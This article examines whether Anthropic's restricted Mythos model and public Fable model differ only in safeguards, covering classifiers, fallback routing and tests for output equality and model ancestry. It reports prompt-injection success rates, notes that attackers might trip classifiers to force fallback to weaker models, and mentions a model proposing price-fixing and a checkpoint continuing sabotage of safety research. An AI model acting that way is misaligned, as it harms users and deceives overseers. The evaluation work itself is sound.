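# Checking a developer's claim that a restricted AI model and its public release differ only in safeguards

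## What the developer claims and how the two systems are built

On 9 June 2026 the American AI company Anthropic released one large language model under two names. It made Claude Fable 5 available to the general public and limited Claude Mythos 5 to organisations it had vetted, beginning with ones that defend widely used software. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes them as "two configurations of a new large language model". It states that Fable 5 "has the same underlying model weights as Mythos 5", with added safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

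In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a limited group of defenders under Project Glasswing because it would not sell the model openly. By early June about 200 groups had access or were about to get it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic hoped to offer the same capabilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards, and Fable 5 is the resulting public release. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a strategy the leading labs are converging on, because it lets them sell their strongest cyber models and still control who gets them.

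Much of the safety evidence for the public model, Fable 5, depends on it having the same weights as Mythos 5. For each evaluation, Anthropic chose to test either Mythos 5 without safeguards, to see what the model can do, or Fable 5 with them, to see what a member of the public would get. It ran its automated alignment assessment, which checks for behaviour such as deception and cooperation with misuse, on Mythos 5. In its launch post, Anthropic then said that Fable 5's level of alignment "will be similar" because the underlying model is the same. It made the same inference about resistance to malicious instructions planted in a model's working material, where the system card gives results for Mythos 5 "and by extension Fable 5".

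### Weights and what surrounds them

A large language model is stored as a very large set of numbers, called weights, whose values are set during training. When someone sends text, software splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Evaluators usually work with the log probability, log p(next token | text so far), so that they can add values across successive tokens instead of multiplying probabilities. The same weights with the same input give the same probabilities, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

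Some of a model's caution is also in its weights. After the first, broad stage of training, Anthropic trained the model further to behave as an assistant in line with a written constitution, and models trained this way decline some harmful requests on their own. Both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have this caution. To measure dangerous capabilities without it, Anthropic also made a "helpful-only" version with the harmlessness safeguards removed. It used an early one for expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful help) and for trials of whether the model helps people plan biological or chemical attacks. Some results in the card therefore come from a version that no customer, public or vetted, can use. Anthropic says in a footnote that it "did not directly compare performance" between this version and the final Mythos 5, though it expects the relevant capabilities to be broadly similar.

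A configuration is everything that turns weights into a service. It includes the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's message. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that the safety instructions on claude.ai improved the model's handling of harmful requests, in both single exchanges and longer conversations, with no change to the weights. The configuration also includes sampling settings, which control how the software picks tokens from the model's probabilities, for instance how often it takes a less likely one. An effort setting lets customers control how much the model reasons before it answers.

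Two other techniques, adapters and steering vectors, make the word "underlying" ambiguous. An adapter is a small set of extra trained weights. In a common design, the developer leaves a large table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter with an inner width of 8 adds 65,536, less than half a percent, and can still change behaviour noticeably. A steering vector is a fixed direction v that software adds to the model's internal activity h while the model runs, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. The weights don't change. In its own research, Anthropic steered Mythos 5 against "grader awareness", the model's internal signs that something is grading its work, and found that this affected how the model communicated in coding tasks.

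A developer could run an adapter or a steering vector in only one configuration, and it would still be literally true that both have the same underlying weights. But that might not satisfy the claim as a customer understands it.

### One request through both systems

Suppose a user asks Fable 5 for working code to exploit a flaw in a mail server. Fable 5 runs behind classifiers, which are separate AI systems that flag requests or answers in a sensitive area and prevent the main model from responding. They also look for jailbreaks, that is, attempts to get round the safeguards. In the launch post Anthropic lists three areas that they cover:

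- cybersecurity, including offensive work in a broad sense as well as the writing of exploits
- biology and chemistry, where at launch most requests set them off
- distillation, the large-scale collection of a model's answers in order to train a competing one

The system card lists a fourth safeguarded area, the development of frontier AI models, such as building pretraining pipelines or designing accelerator chips. Within two days of launch, Anthropic replaced the first version of the safeguard for this area, which had worked differently from the others. Older, narrower classifiers against chemical and biological weapons also run, as they do on all the company's recent frontier models.

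If no classifier reacts, Fable 5 answers, and Anthropic describes its performance in these cases as "effectively the same as that of Mythos 5". In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions triggered no classifier. A safeguard's trigger rate is the share of cases in which it acts. The rate of under 5% here is per session and cannot be read as a rate per request, because a session may contain one request or several hundred.

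The mail-server request would very probably trip the cyber classifier. At launch, the web, desktop and mobile apps passed such requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and told the user so. This is called a fallback. In the API, the interface by which other companies' software calls the model, the request stops unless the customer has asked for a fallback. *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic's documentation for developers, explains that the reply arrives as a technically successful response marked as a refusal, with a note of which classifier declined the request. The customer can then have Anthropic's servers retry on another model, have its own software do so through a ready-made component, or build the retry by hand. In some other Claude interfaces the fallback is automatic and the customer cannot turn it off, though the system records an event each time.

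For an outside evaluator, the API without fallback is the cleanest of these routes because no Opus answers can be mixed with Fable answers. Anthropic does not charge for a request refused "before any output is generated", which implies that some refusals come after the answer has begun. An evaluator who compares texts has to exclude these partial answers.

When a Glasswing partner with access to Mythos 5 sends the same request, no cyber classifier blocks it, so the main model receives it and answers unless its own training leads it to decline. Anthropic reports that, in tests where the model acted as an agent, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models did. A refusal from the restricted model therefore doesn't prove that a classifier is still running.

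All of this is black-box access, meaning that the tester sees what goes in and what comes out. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the log probabilities of tokens, and white-box access gives the tester the weights and all internal activity. Ordinary customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have black-box access. Anthropic never returns either model's raw chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it answers. Customers get a readable summary or, by default, an empty field. The documentation does not list token probabilities among the supported features.

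### Mythos 5 is several configurations

Anthropic describes lifting different safeguards for different users, rather than offering one system with safeguards and one without. According to the launch post, Glasswing partners get "the same model as Claude Fable 5 but with cyber safeguards lifted". A planned programme for biology researchers was to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards and keep the cyber ones. The post describes this second version as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed in one passage and as Mythos 5 in another.

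In its developer documentation, Anthropic states more bluntly that Mythos 5 "does not include these classifiers", without distinguishing between cyber and biology. For the system card, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 "without safeguards" to measure the model's underlying capabilities.

| Configuration, June 2026 | Who used it | Cyber classifiers | Biology and chemistry classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | anyone | on | on |
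| Mythos 5 for Project Glasswing | vetted cyberdefenders | off | apparently on in the launch post; off in the documentation |
| Mythos 5 for biology (planned at launch) | selected researchers | on | off |
| Mythos 5 as tested for the system card | Anthropic and outside testers | off | off |

The disagreement in the second row affects what happens when a security engineer at a Glasswing partner asks Mythos 5 an advanced virology question. According to the launch post, a biology classifier should catch the question, while the documentation implies that the main model should answer it. A partner willing to send a handful of such questions could find out which description holds for its account. The documentation is probably just simplified, as documentation for programmers often is. But anyone comparing the restricted model with the public one has to say which row of the table they mean, because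 a Glasswing account and a biology account could give different answers to the same prompt even with identical weights.

### The 5.1 and 5.2 pairs

Anthropic suspended access to both models in June and restored it in July. In August it loosened the public model's biology safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this change cut blocked requests by about 85% but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The public model kept its name, so measurements of "Fable 5" from June and late August apply to different configurations.

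The second pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, followed in September. Anthropic made its strongest statement about the weights in the card for this pair, where it describes the models as two configurations "sharing identical model weights". The card describes the safeguards in two different ways. In the introduction, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.1 "relaxes certain of those domain-specific safeguards" for vetted users. One page later, explaining how it chose what to test, it writes that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards". The first phrase most likely describes what customers get, and the second what Anthropic's testers used. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) supports this reading. Anthropic writes there that the two models differ in their "levels of safeguards" and that those on Mythos 5.1 are designed to support work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, which implies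 that customers get a version with some safeguards.

This release also changed which uses are public and which are restricted. Fable 5.1 now lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, and Anthropic reports that its cyber safeguards catch fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch.

The wording is softer again for the current pair, released on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls Fable and Mythos "the same underlying model", with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the new system card, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) says the only difference is that Mythos 5.2 has more permissive safeguards, chiefly in those two fields. There is no sign that Anthropic meant to retreat from "identical model weights", but the two phrases are not equivalent. A model with an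 adapter added could be called the same underlying model as the version without one, but it would be a stretch to say that the two have identical weights. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, also attributes the gaps between the two models' benchmark scores to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene.

The fallback has changed too. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications now send requests flagged for cybersecurity to Opus 4.8 and those flagged for biology to Opus 5, while API customers have to set up their own fallback. Someone testing the public release through an app may therefore get answers from three different models, depending on the topic.

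As for who may use what today:

- Subscribers to the Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans can use Fable 5.2. So can developers, through Anthropic's own platform or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
- Mythos 5.2 is for vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists. Security teams apply through the Cyber Verification Program, biomedical researchers through the Life Sciences Verification Program.
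- Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches, also runs on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic opened it to all Claude Enterprise customers, so a firm can use the restricted model indirectly, for this one job, without direct access to it.

An outside evaluator can easily buy access to Fable 5.2. The two programmes are a poorer fit, because Anthropic describes them as routes for people who do security or biomedical work, and checking the company's claims is neither. By default, Anthropic also keeps the traffic on both models for 30 days for safety monitoring, so evaluators cannot count on their prompts being private.

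Both models cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The June pair also had equal prices, as well as equal limits on input and output length. One would expect these matches if both models in a pair used the same weights, but they are weak evidence because a company can set any price it likes, and a retrained copy normally has the same size and limits as the original.

The practice has also spread to models with a single name. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* noted that the Cyber Verification Program already gave vetted defenders reduced safeguards on the company's Opus and Sonnet models. Two customers using "Opus 5.5" can therefore have different safeguards.

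### A difference around the weights or in them

Anthropic attributes the difference between its two models to safeguards outside the weights. A developer could instead change the weights, by training the public model a little further on security work until it stops declining such requests, and offer this fine-tuned variant to vetted customers. From the outside, the variant may look much like Mythos, because it would also be a restricted model with a name similar to the public one's that helps with requests the public one refuses.

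The two designs call for different tests. If both services use the same weights and differ only in the safeguards around them, their answers to harmless prompts, where no safeguard acts, should be drawn from the same probabilities. A change in safeguards could explain a repeatable difference on those prompts only if one of the safeguards alters answers without stopping them. With a fine-tuned variant, small differences on harmless prompts are expected, because training on one subject tends to shift a model's probabilities on others, so finding them would not refute the developer's claim. It would be more useful to measure how far the variant has drifted and whether safety results for one model still hold for the other. That requires separate safety tests of both models or a direct comparison of their weights.

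OpenAI is the nearest comparison. Axios reported in June that it runs a trusted-access programme for its own cyber-capable models. In the benchmark table for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic attributes OpenAI's cybersecurity score to GPT-6 Cyber and its other scores to GPT-6 Astra. The separate names don't establish whether OpenAI retrained GPT-6 Cyber or only changed its safeguards, and Anthropic's table is not an authoritative source on how OpenAI built it. The table has no cybersecurity score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, so it gives no evidence of a comparable pair of Google models. Before testing GPT-6 Cyber, an evaluator would need OpenAI to state whether it retrained the model. Otherwise, a difference between GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6 Astra on a harmless prompt could be either a broken promise or what OpenAI intended.

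## Splitting the claim into statements that can be checked separately

Even if a developer states that it did not retrain a model, that covers only one part of what its customers use. A full description of a deployed system has eight parts:

S = (W, I, A, V, C, R, F, T)

- W: the weights
- I: the instructions the developer adds, mainly the system prompt
- A: any adapters
- V: any steering vectors, with their strengths
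- C: the classifiers, with the thresholds at which they flag something
- R: the routing rules, which settle where a request goes before and after a flag
- F: the fallback model or models
- T: the sampling settings, including the effort level

Everything after W is the configuration. F differs from the other items because a fallback model is a complete system with its own weights and classifiers. At launch, Fable 5 ran on two sets of weights, its own and those of Opus 4.8, and the claim about "the same weights" concerns only the first set.

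Two systems differ only in safeguards if they have the same W, if every other difference between them appears on a published list, and if everything on that list is there to prevent misuse. Under this definition, a developer may count an adapter as a safeguard, such as one trained to decline virology questions, provided it lists the adapter. But unlike a classifier, which acts on only some requests, an adapter, a steering vector or a system prompt acts on every request, so there would be no requests left on which testers could expect the two systems to match.

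### Five statements

The definition directly requires that the two systems have identical weights and that the list of differences is complete. The list must also be accurate, meaning that each safeguard acts as described. If these conditions hold, the two systems should behave alike whenever no safeguard acts, which is probably what most customers take the claim to mean. Because developers keep changing their services, all of this must remain true after launch.

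| Statement | What would refute it | What would support it | Least access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights are identical | Any difference between the two weight files | Matching fingerprints of the files, with proof that each service loads its file | White-box access to both, or fingerprints and proof from a trusted party |
| The list of differences is complete | One difference that is not on it | A comparison of the full settings of both services | Black-box access can refute it; supporting it takes the developer's configuration records |
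| Each safeguard acts as described | A fallback without the promised notice, an answer from the wrong model, or far more misses than stated | Agreement with the description over many varied requests | Black-box access to each service whose safeguards are in question |
| The two behave alike when no safeguard acts | A repeatable difference on prompts that no safeguard touches | No difference in a test large enough to find one that matters | Black-box access to both |
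| All this stays true after launch | A later test that fails, or an unannounced change | Dated repeat tests and a public change log | The same access as before, kept open |

If the weights are identical, the list of safeguards is complete, and those safeguards act only on some requests, the two models will behave alike on the rest. A repeatable difference on harmless prompts therefore shows that the weights differ or the list is incomplete, but not which. The reverse doesn't hold, because two slightly different sets of weights can give answers that no practical test would tell apart.

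People outside the company can easily mistake these statements for one claim. The blogger paddo (2026) recalls in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that many users thought Fable 5 had become worse when it returned in July. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking firm showed within a day that the weights were the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Although a benchmark can show that rerouting explains a drop in scores, it can't show that the weights are the same.

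A checker also needs to know which weights each result came from. Developers save many snapshots of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and testers often work on an early one. Anthropic reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined a pre-release checkpoint of Mythos 5. Applying those findings to Fable 5 requires showing that they hold for the final weights of Mythos 5, the restricted model, and then that they also hold for Fable 5, the public one. Proof that the two released models match would cover only the second step.

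To check the list of differences, an evaluator first has to decide which document contains it. Anthropic mentions only the cybersecurity and biology safeguards in the introduction to the June system card, and adds those for distillation and frontier AI development on the next page. A tester who took the introduction as the full list would wrongly count a fallback on a question about pretraining pipelines as an undisclosed difference.

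The claim can also become false even if neither Fable nor Mythos changes. In June Anthropic defined the fallback in its apps as the most recent Opus model. Under that rule, a new Opus release changes F and therefore the answers Fable's users get to flagged requests.

### What it means for two systems to behave alike

Suppose the restricted model has no classifiers, and the public release differs from it only in having classifiers and a fallback model. Let m(y | x) be the probability that the main model gives answer y to request x, and f(y | x) the same for the fallback model. Let c(x, y) be the probability that a classifier flags the request or the answer. The trigger rate for request x is then

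t(x) = Σ m(y | x) c(x, y), summed over all possible answers y,

and the public release gives answer y with probability

p(y | x) = m(y | x) (1 − c(x, y)) + t(x) f(y | x).

The left-hand term covers answers from the main model that get past the classifiers, and the right-hand term covers answers from the fallback model. The restricted model gives y with probability m(y | x), so both systems give each answer the same probability on a request that never triggers a classifier.

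A clean comparison requires prompts that almost never trigger a classifier. On other prompts, discarding the flagged answers and comparing the rest can show a clear difference between two systems with identical weights. Suppose the underlying model includes working exploit code in one of every ten answers to a vague question about mail servers, and the public release's classifier catches all of those answers. A tenth of the restricted model's answers would then contain an exploit, while none of the public release's remaining answers would.

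The formula also implies that the two systems' rates of any outcome a test counts, such as "the agent obeyed the attacker", can differ by at most the trigger rate. In a long task, the relevant trigger rate is the share of runs in which a safeguard acts at least once.

### Carrying safety results from Mythos to Fable

Anthropic relies on the shared weights mainly to avoid testing everything twice. In its launch post, it inferred only that Fable 5's alignment "will be similar". In the June card, Anthropic explained that it had run its tests of agents only on Mythos 5 because, it argued, testing Fable 5 would mix the safeguards' effects with the model's own response. It went further than the launch post by stating that Fable 5 "inherits the behaviors reported here", and that the classifiers and fallback provide "an additional layer of protection on top".

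The reason is a good one for someone studying the model. But the conclusion about protection depends on the fallback never making things worse, which is true only if the fallback model does at least as well as the main model on the requests it receives.

In some tests the issue doesn't arise. Andon Labs, an outside testing company, had Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business, and the model proposed price-fixing to its competitors. Anthropic notes that no part of this test triggered a fallback, and concludes that it was entirely a test of the underlying Mythos 5 model. That conclusion is correct if the weights are identical and no unlisted safeguard was active.

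Anthropic reported at launch that the trigger rate was under 5% of sessions. Even a rate that low can matter, because many of the failures that safety tests look for are rarer. In one test of coding agents in the June card, attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 in 0.45% of attempts. A trigger rate of 5% could in principle make that figure twelve times as high. In tests that deliberately involve misuse or hacking, the trigger rate is usually much higher than 5%.

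### Alignment with the safeguards on

Anthropic's automated audit uses one AI model to draw out bad behaviour from the model under test and another to score the result. The main results are for Mythos without its public safeguards, but Anthropic also ran a smaller audit of the public system for each of the first two pairs.

In June, Anthropic tested Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 with their production classifiers on, running about 440 investigations on each. A helpful-only version of Opus 4.8 acted as the investigator, using only scenarios meant to elicit misuse. Over half of Fable 5's conversations fell back to Opus. Fable 5 still appeared less open to misuse than Opus 4.8 or the other recent models. This result is reassuring for anyone choosing between public models, but it provides little evidence about the inference because the comparison did not include Mythos 5.

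The September audit did compare the two models, using about 720 investigations for each. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks measured "slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone". It explains that the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. A classifier reacts to the subject of a request, so it may flag one that the main model would have declined anyway. Blocking that request still results in a refusal, but passing it to a fallback model gives the user a second try with a model that may be more willing to answer.

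Anthropic calls these regressions minor and notes that the fallback models are also less capable of giving dangerous help. It adds that at scores this low, the audit largely measures willingness to give slight help rather than how severe the harm would be. So the result doesn't make Fable 5.1 the more dangerous of the two. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Fable 5.1 on prohibited hacking help because it had no cyber classifiers.

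The design makes it hard to say how much of the difference comes from the fallback. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 with every classifier except the cyber ones, although "alone" suggests it had no safeguards, and flags stopped the model instead of passing the conversation to another. C, R and F therefore all differed between the two systems. A run of Fable 5.1 that blocked flagged requests would have isolated the effect of the fallback models. The Mythos 5.1 in this audit also differed from the version for vetted life scientists, which has relaxed biology safeguards and presumably keeps the cyber ones.

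"Similar" still fairly describes what the September audit found. But the findings already contradict, in a small way, the stronger idea that Fable inherits Mythos's behaviour and the safeguards only add protection.

### Prompt injection, split by which model answered

The failure is much larger for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page. For the September card, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks on and reported which model answered. The figures below come from tests without the extra probes Anthropic uses to detect injected instructions. Those marked "roughly" are calculated from its published totals.

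| Test of Fable 5.1 | Share that fell back | Attacks that succeeded on a fallback model | Attacks that succeeded on Fable 5.1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, automated attacker | 95% of requests | 9.77% | 0 of 369 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | about 64% of requests | roughly 90% | 0 of 2,826 |
| Browser use | 16% of attempts | 21, roughly 12% | 8, roughly 0.9% |
| Computer use | 10% of requests | 1 | 1 |
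| Benchmark of fixed attacks | 23% of runs | 1 of 1,653 (0.06%) | 4 of 5,471 (0.07%) |

In the coding test with the automated attacker, the overall success rate was 9.26%, and almost all the successes came from Opus 4.8, so the result is almost no evidence about Fable 5.1's own weights. In the three evaluations that didn't test coding, 13 attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 itself. Paddo's claim that every successful break in these evaluations ran on the fallback model is therefore true only of the coding tests.

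Later results for Fable 5 test the June inference more directly. In the June card, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 inherited Mythos 5's gains in robustness, "making it our most robust generally-available model". On that card's coding test, attacks succeeded in 0.45% of attempts against Mythos 5 and 7.03% against Opus 4.8 with reasoning turned on. In September, Anthropic reported a rate of 9.70% on the same kind of test for Fable 5 with its fallbacks. The ratio of about 21 to 1 between the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rates is only a rough guide, since the runs were months apart and their settings may have differed. But the public release performed like Opus 4.8 rather than Mythos 5, because Opus 4.8 answered 99% of the requests.

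The attackers' training probably explains part of the gap between the models. Gray Swan, the security company behind the coding attacker, trained it against earlier Claude models, and Anthropic developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, a close relative of the fallback model. The fallback made no difference on Gray Swan's benchmark of fixed attacks, which the company chose because they worked against many models. So whether a fallback weakens a system depends on whether the attacks suit the older model.

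The zeros in the table also do not show that Fable 5.1 is immune. With no successes in 369 independent tries, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.8% at the 95% confidence level, above the 0.45% for Mythos 5. The 2,826 requests in the test with the stronger attacker lower that limit to about 0.1%, but requests within the same 40 scenarios are hardly independent. Fable 5.1 also answered only the requests that its classifiers let through, which may have contained the milder attacks. To learn how the main model responds to the blocked requests, someone would have to run the full set on Mythos 5.1 with the classifiers off.

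An attacker could also trigger a fallback to the weaker model if hidden text that looks like hacking is enough to trip the cyber classifier. The published split doesn't establish whether the attacks or the coding tasks caused the fallbacks. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. The injection probes already cut the attack success rate from 9.26% to 2.05% in the test with the automated attacker.

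### Instructions can matter more than classifiers

Like fallback, the system prompt can change safety results. In June, Anthropic measured how often the models responded appropriately in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 scored 58% and Mythos 5 scored 54%, each with a margin of error of 14 points. With the claude.ai system prompt, Fable 5 scored 96%.

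The two scores without a prompt fit identical weights, but the margins are so wide that they would also fit two rather different models. The prompt made a difference of 38 points, so quoting the Mythos 5 figure to describe the Claude app would have made the app look much worse than it was.

Anthropic's labels make this kind of mistake easy. In one part of the September card, "Mythos 5.1" means results through the API with no system prompt and "Fable 5.1" means results on claude.ai with a system prompt, so the names there mark a difference in I rather than in C. In a table on election integrity, the claude.ai score in the row for Mythos 5.1 comes from Fable 5.1. Anthropic says so in the caption, but a reader who copies only the number would miss it. Reviewers understandably add to the problem. Mowshowitz, for example, calls both models Mythos by default and mentions Fable only where the difference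 seems important.

### Which results carry over

If the weights are identical and the list of differences is complete, some results hold for both systems:

- What the model can do without safeguards. This is also the best estimate of what someone could get from Fable by fully bypassing its classifiers, or by stealing the weights.
- Findings about how the model behaved during training, and about its internal activity on a given input.
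- Results of any test in which the logs show that no safeguard acted, provided the instructions and effort level were the same.

The logs matter for that last group. In June, Anthropic left Fable 5 out of a test of social bias because its added safeguards were "not relevant to the type of requests". That is very likely true, but it is a judgement about what the classifiers will react to, and Anthropic says they also catch harmless requests. Counting the fallbacks, as in the vending-machine test, takes little work and shows whether the classifiers reacted.

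Other results need to be measured separately on each configuration. These include cooperation with misuse, because a classifier or a fallback model may replace the main model's decision, and resistance to prompt injection, especially for coding agents. They also include results on long tasks that touch on security, biology or AI development, and any behaviour that a system prompt is meant to change.

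Combining published results for Mythos with those for the fallback model does not remove the need for the extra measurement. For Fable 5 on the coding test, this method predicts a success rate of about 7%, fairly close to the 9.70% that Anthropic measured. But it requires the trigger rate on that particular test, which somebody has to measure on the public release anyway. A fallback model also often takes over halfway through a conversation that another model began, and models can behave differently there than from a fresh start. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, as Anthropic reports them, the Mythos 5 checkpoint never sabotaged safety research unprompted, but it actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time when testers placed it in the middle of a transcript where sabotage was already under way.

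## Comparing outputs to test whether two services run the same model

Someone with access to both Fable and Mythos can test whether they behave alike when no safeguard acts by comparing answers from each. Two kinds of test can help, both of which researchers developed mostly to catch companies that advertise one model and quietly serve a cheaper one.

An evaluator can look for any difference between two services' answers (an equality test) or for an unusual resemblance between them (an ancestry test), which would suggest that both models come from the same original even if somebody has since retrained one of them. Some of these tests need only black-box access to both models, while others also need log probabilities from one of them.

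### How many answers a comparison takes

Suppose an evaluator asks two services to name a European city at random. One answers Lisbon 30% of the time and the other 25%. To notice the gap reliably, the evaluator has to settle two error rates in advance. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when the services are in fact the same, usually 5%. The power is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, usually 80%. For two rates p and q, the evaluator then needs about

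n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

answers from each service, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For rates of 30% and 25%, this gives 7.84 × 0.3975 / 0.0025, or about 1,250 answers from each.

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of answers needed, so telling 30% from 27.5% takes about 5,100 answers from each service. Cost isn't much of an obstacle, since 2,500 answers of 500 tokens each cost about $63 at Fable 5.1's price of $50 per million output tokens. Testing many questions separately raises the risk of a false alarm. Twenty comparisons, each with a 5% false alarm rate, have a 64% chance of at least one, so the evaluator has to use a stricter threshold or combine the questions in a single test.

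### Comparing whole answers

Counting one word wastes most of the information in a longer answer. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, showed how to compare whole answers instead. Their method starts with a score k for how alike two answers to the same prompt are. The evaluator averages this score over pairs of answers from one service, over pairs from the other, and over mixed pairs with one answer from each. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) combines the three averages:

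MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are independent answers from service P, z and z′ are independent answers from service Q, and E is the average. If the two services are the same, a pair with one answer from each service is on average as similar as a pair from a single service, so the MMD is zero.

In the Lisbon example, the score could be 1 if both answers name Lisbon or neither does, and 0 otherwise. Two answers from the first service then match with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, two from the second with probability 0.625, and a mixed pair with probability 0.60. The MMD is 0.58 + 0.625 − 2 × 0.60 = 0.005.

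For longer answers, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token, or the same character if the service returns only text. To judge whether chance could explain the distance, the evaluator can pool all the answers, split them randomly into two groups and recompute the MMD, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the one between the two services, the test rejects the hypothesis that the services are the same.

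Gao and colleagues tried this on five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They collected about ten 50-token continuations of each of 25 Wikipedia snippets. Then they altered the models as a provider might, by watermarking the text or by quantization, which means storing the weights less precisely to save money. The test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4%, though it was much weaker against the mildest change, storing the weights as 16-bit numbers. They also checked 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models against the weights that Meta had published, at a cost of less than a dollar each, and 11 failed.

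Their result on fine-tuning is more relevant to Mythos. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on code, and the test detected the change more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even though the prompts were unrelated to code. So an evaluator might detect a security-trained variant of Mythos from its answers to harmless prompts. But retraining all the weights of a small model is very different from adding a small adapter to a frontier model.

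The position-by-position score can also miss differences between services. Suppose one service answers AA or BB with equal probability and the other answers AB or BA with equal probability. They never give the same answer, yet each position is A half the time in both, so the MMD is exactly zero. Real language models are unlikely to differ in this way, but the example shows that even an MMD of zero would not prove that two services are the same.

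Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed an equality test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service under suspicion, so that its queries look like ordinary traffic:

1. Send 100 ordinary user prompts to the service, once each.
2. Generate 100 answers to each prompt with a trusted copy of the model.
3. Score every answer using the trusted copy's probabilities. The score is the average logarithm of the tokens' ranks, where the most probable token has rank 1.
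4. For each prompt, work out where the service's score falls among the 100 trusted scores, as a fraction from 0 to 1, and break ties at random.

If the two models are the same, the fractions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far n sorted fractions r₁ to rₙ depart from that:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]²

Zhu and colleagues used models with 2 to 11 billion parameters. Their test detected adapters within the first pass through 500 training examples, but both it and the MMD test mostly missed models stored at 8-bit precision. If Anthropic served one of its two models at lower precision than the other, the phrase "identical model weights" would be strictly false, and neither test would be likely to detect the difference.

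Small technical differences can cause false alarms too. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same model on two types of chip, the rank-based test reported a difference in 6% to 9% of trials and the MMD test in 8% to 14%, against an intended 5%. One commercial service failed the MMD test every time because it left out a space at the start of each answer. Restoring the space lowered its rejection rate to 21%.

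The rank-based test requires token probabilities from a trusted copy of Fable or Mythos, so Anthropic could run it but an outsider can't. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes both tests from a stricter kind of check, which repeats a particular computation with the same random seed.

### Testing for a common ancestor

In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena send the same short random prompts to a suspected parent model and a suspected child, and record how often both give the same next token. They also measure the child's agreement with a set of control models, because unrelated models agree quite often too. They report a relationship only if the child agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with any control, after correcting for the number of comparisons.

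They tried the method on over 600 public models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the relationships they reported were real, and they found 80% to 90% of those that existed. With more prompts, they found more true relatives but also more false matches between models that were merely similar. But when they used only four controls, picked at random from the more varied of their two collections, fewer than 10% of the reported relationships were real.

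Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, use multiple-choice questions instead. They search 3,000 exam questions for those on which the source model reliably picks the same wrong answer, whatever the order of the options, while an unrelated model rarely picks it. Unrelated models can both be right, but they are much less likely to share an odd set of mistakes. They keep 40 questions, put each to the suspect model with the options in four different orders, and count how often it picks the source model's answer. Choosing the questions requires the source model's scores for each possible next token, but the suspect model only has to return text.

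On 770 pairs of public models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, Stemma identified 87.8% of related pairs at a threshold that misclassified 1% of unrelated pairs as related. The provenance test of Nikolić and colleagues identified 19.4% of the same related pairs. Much of the gap arose because many pairs compared a model given raw text with one given the text in a chat format. When every model received raw text, the provenance test ranked pairs slightly better overall, but Stemma still identified more related pairs at the 1% threshold.

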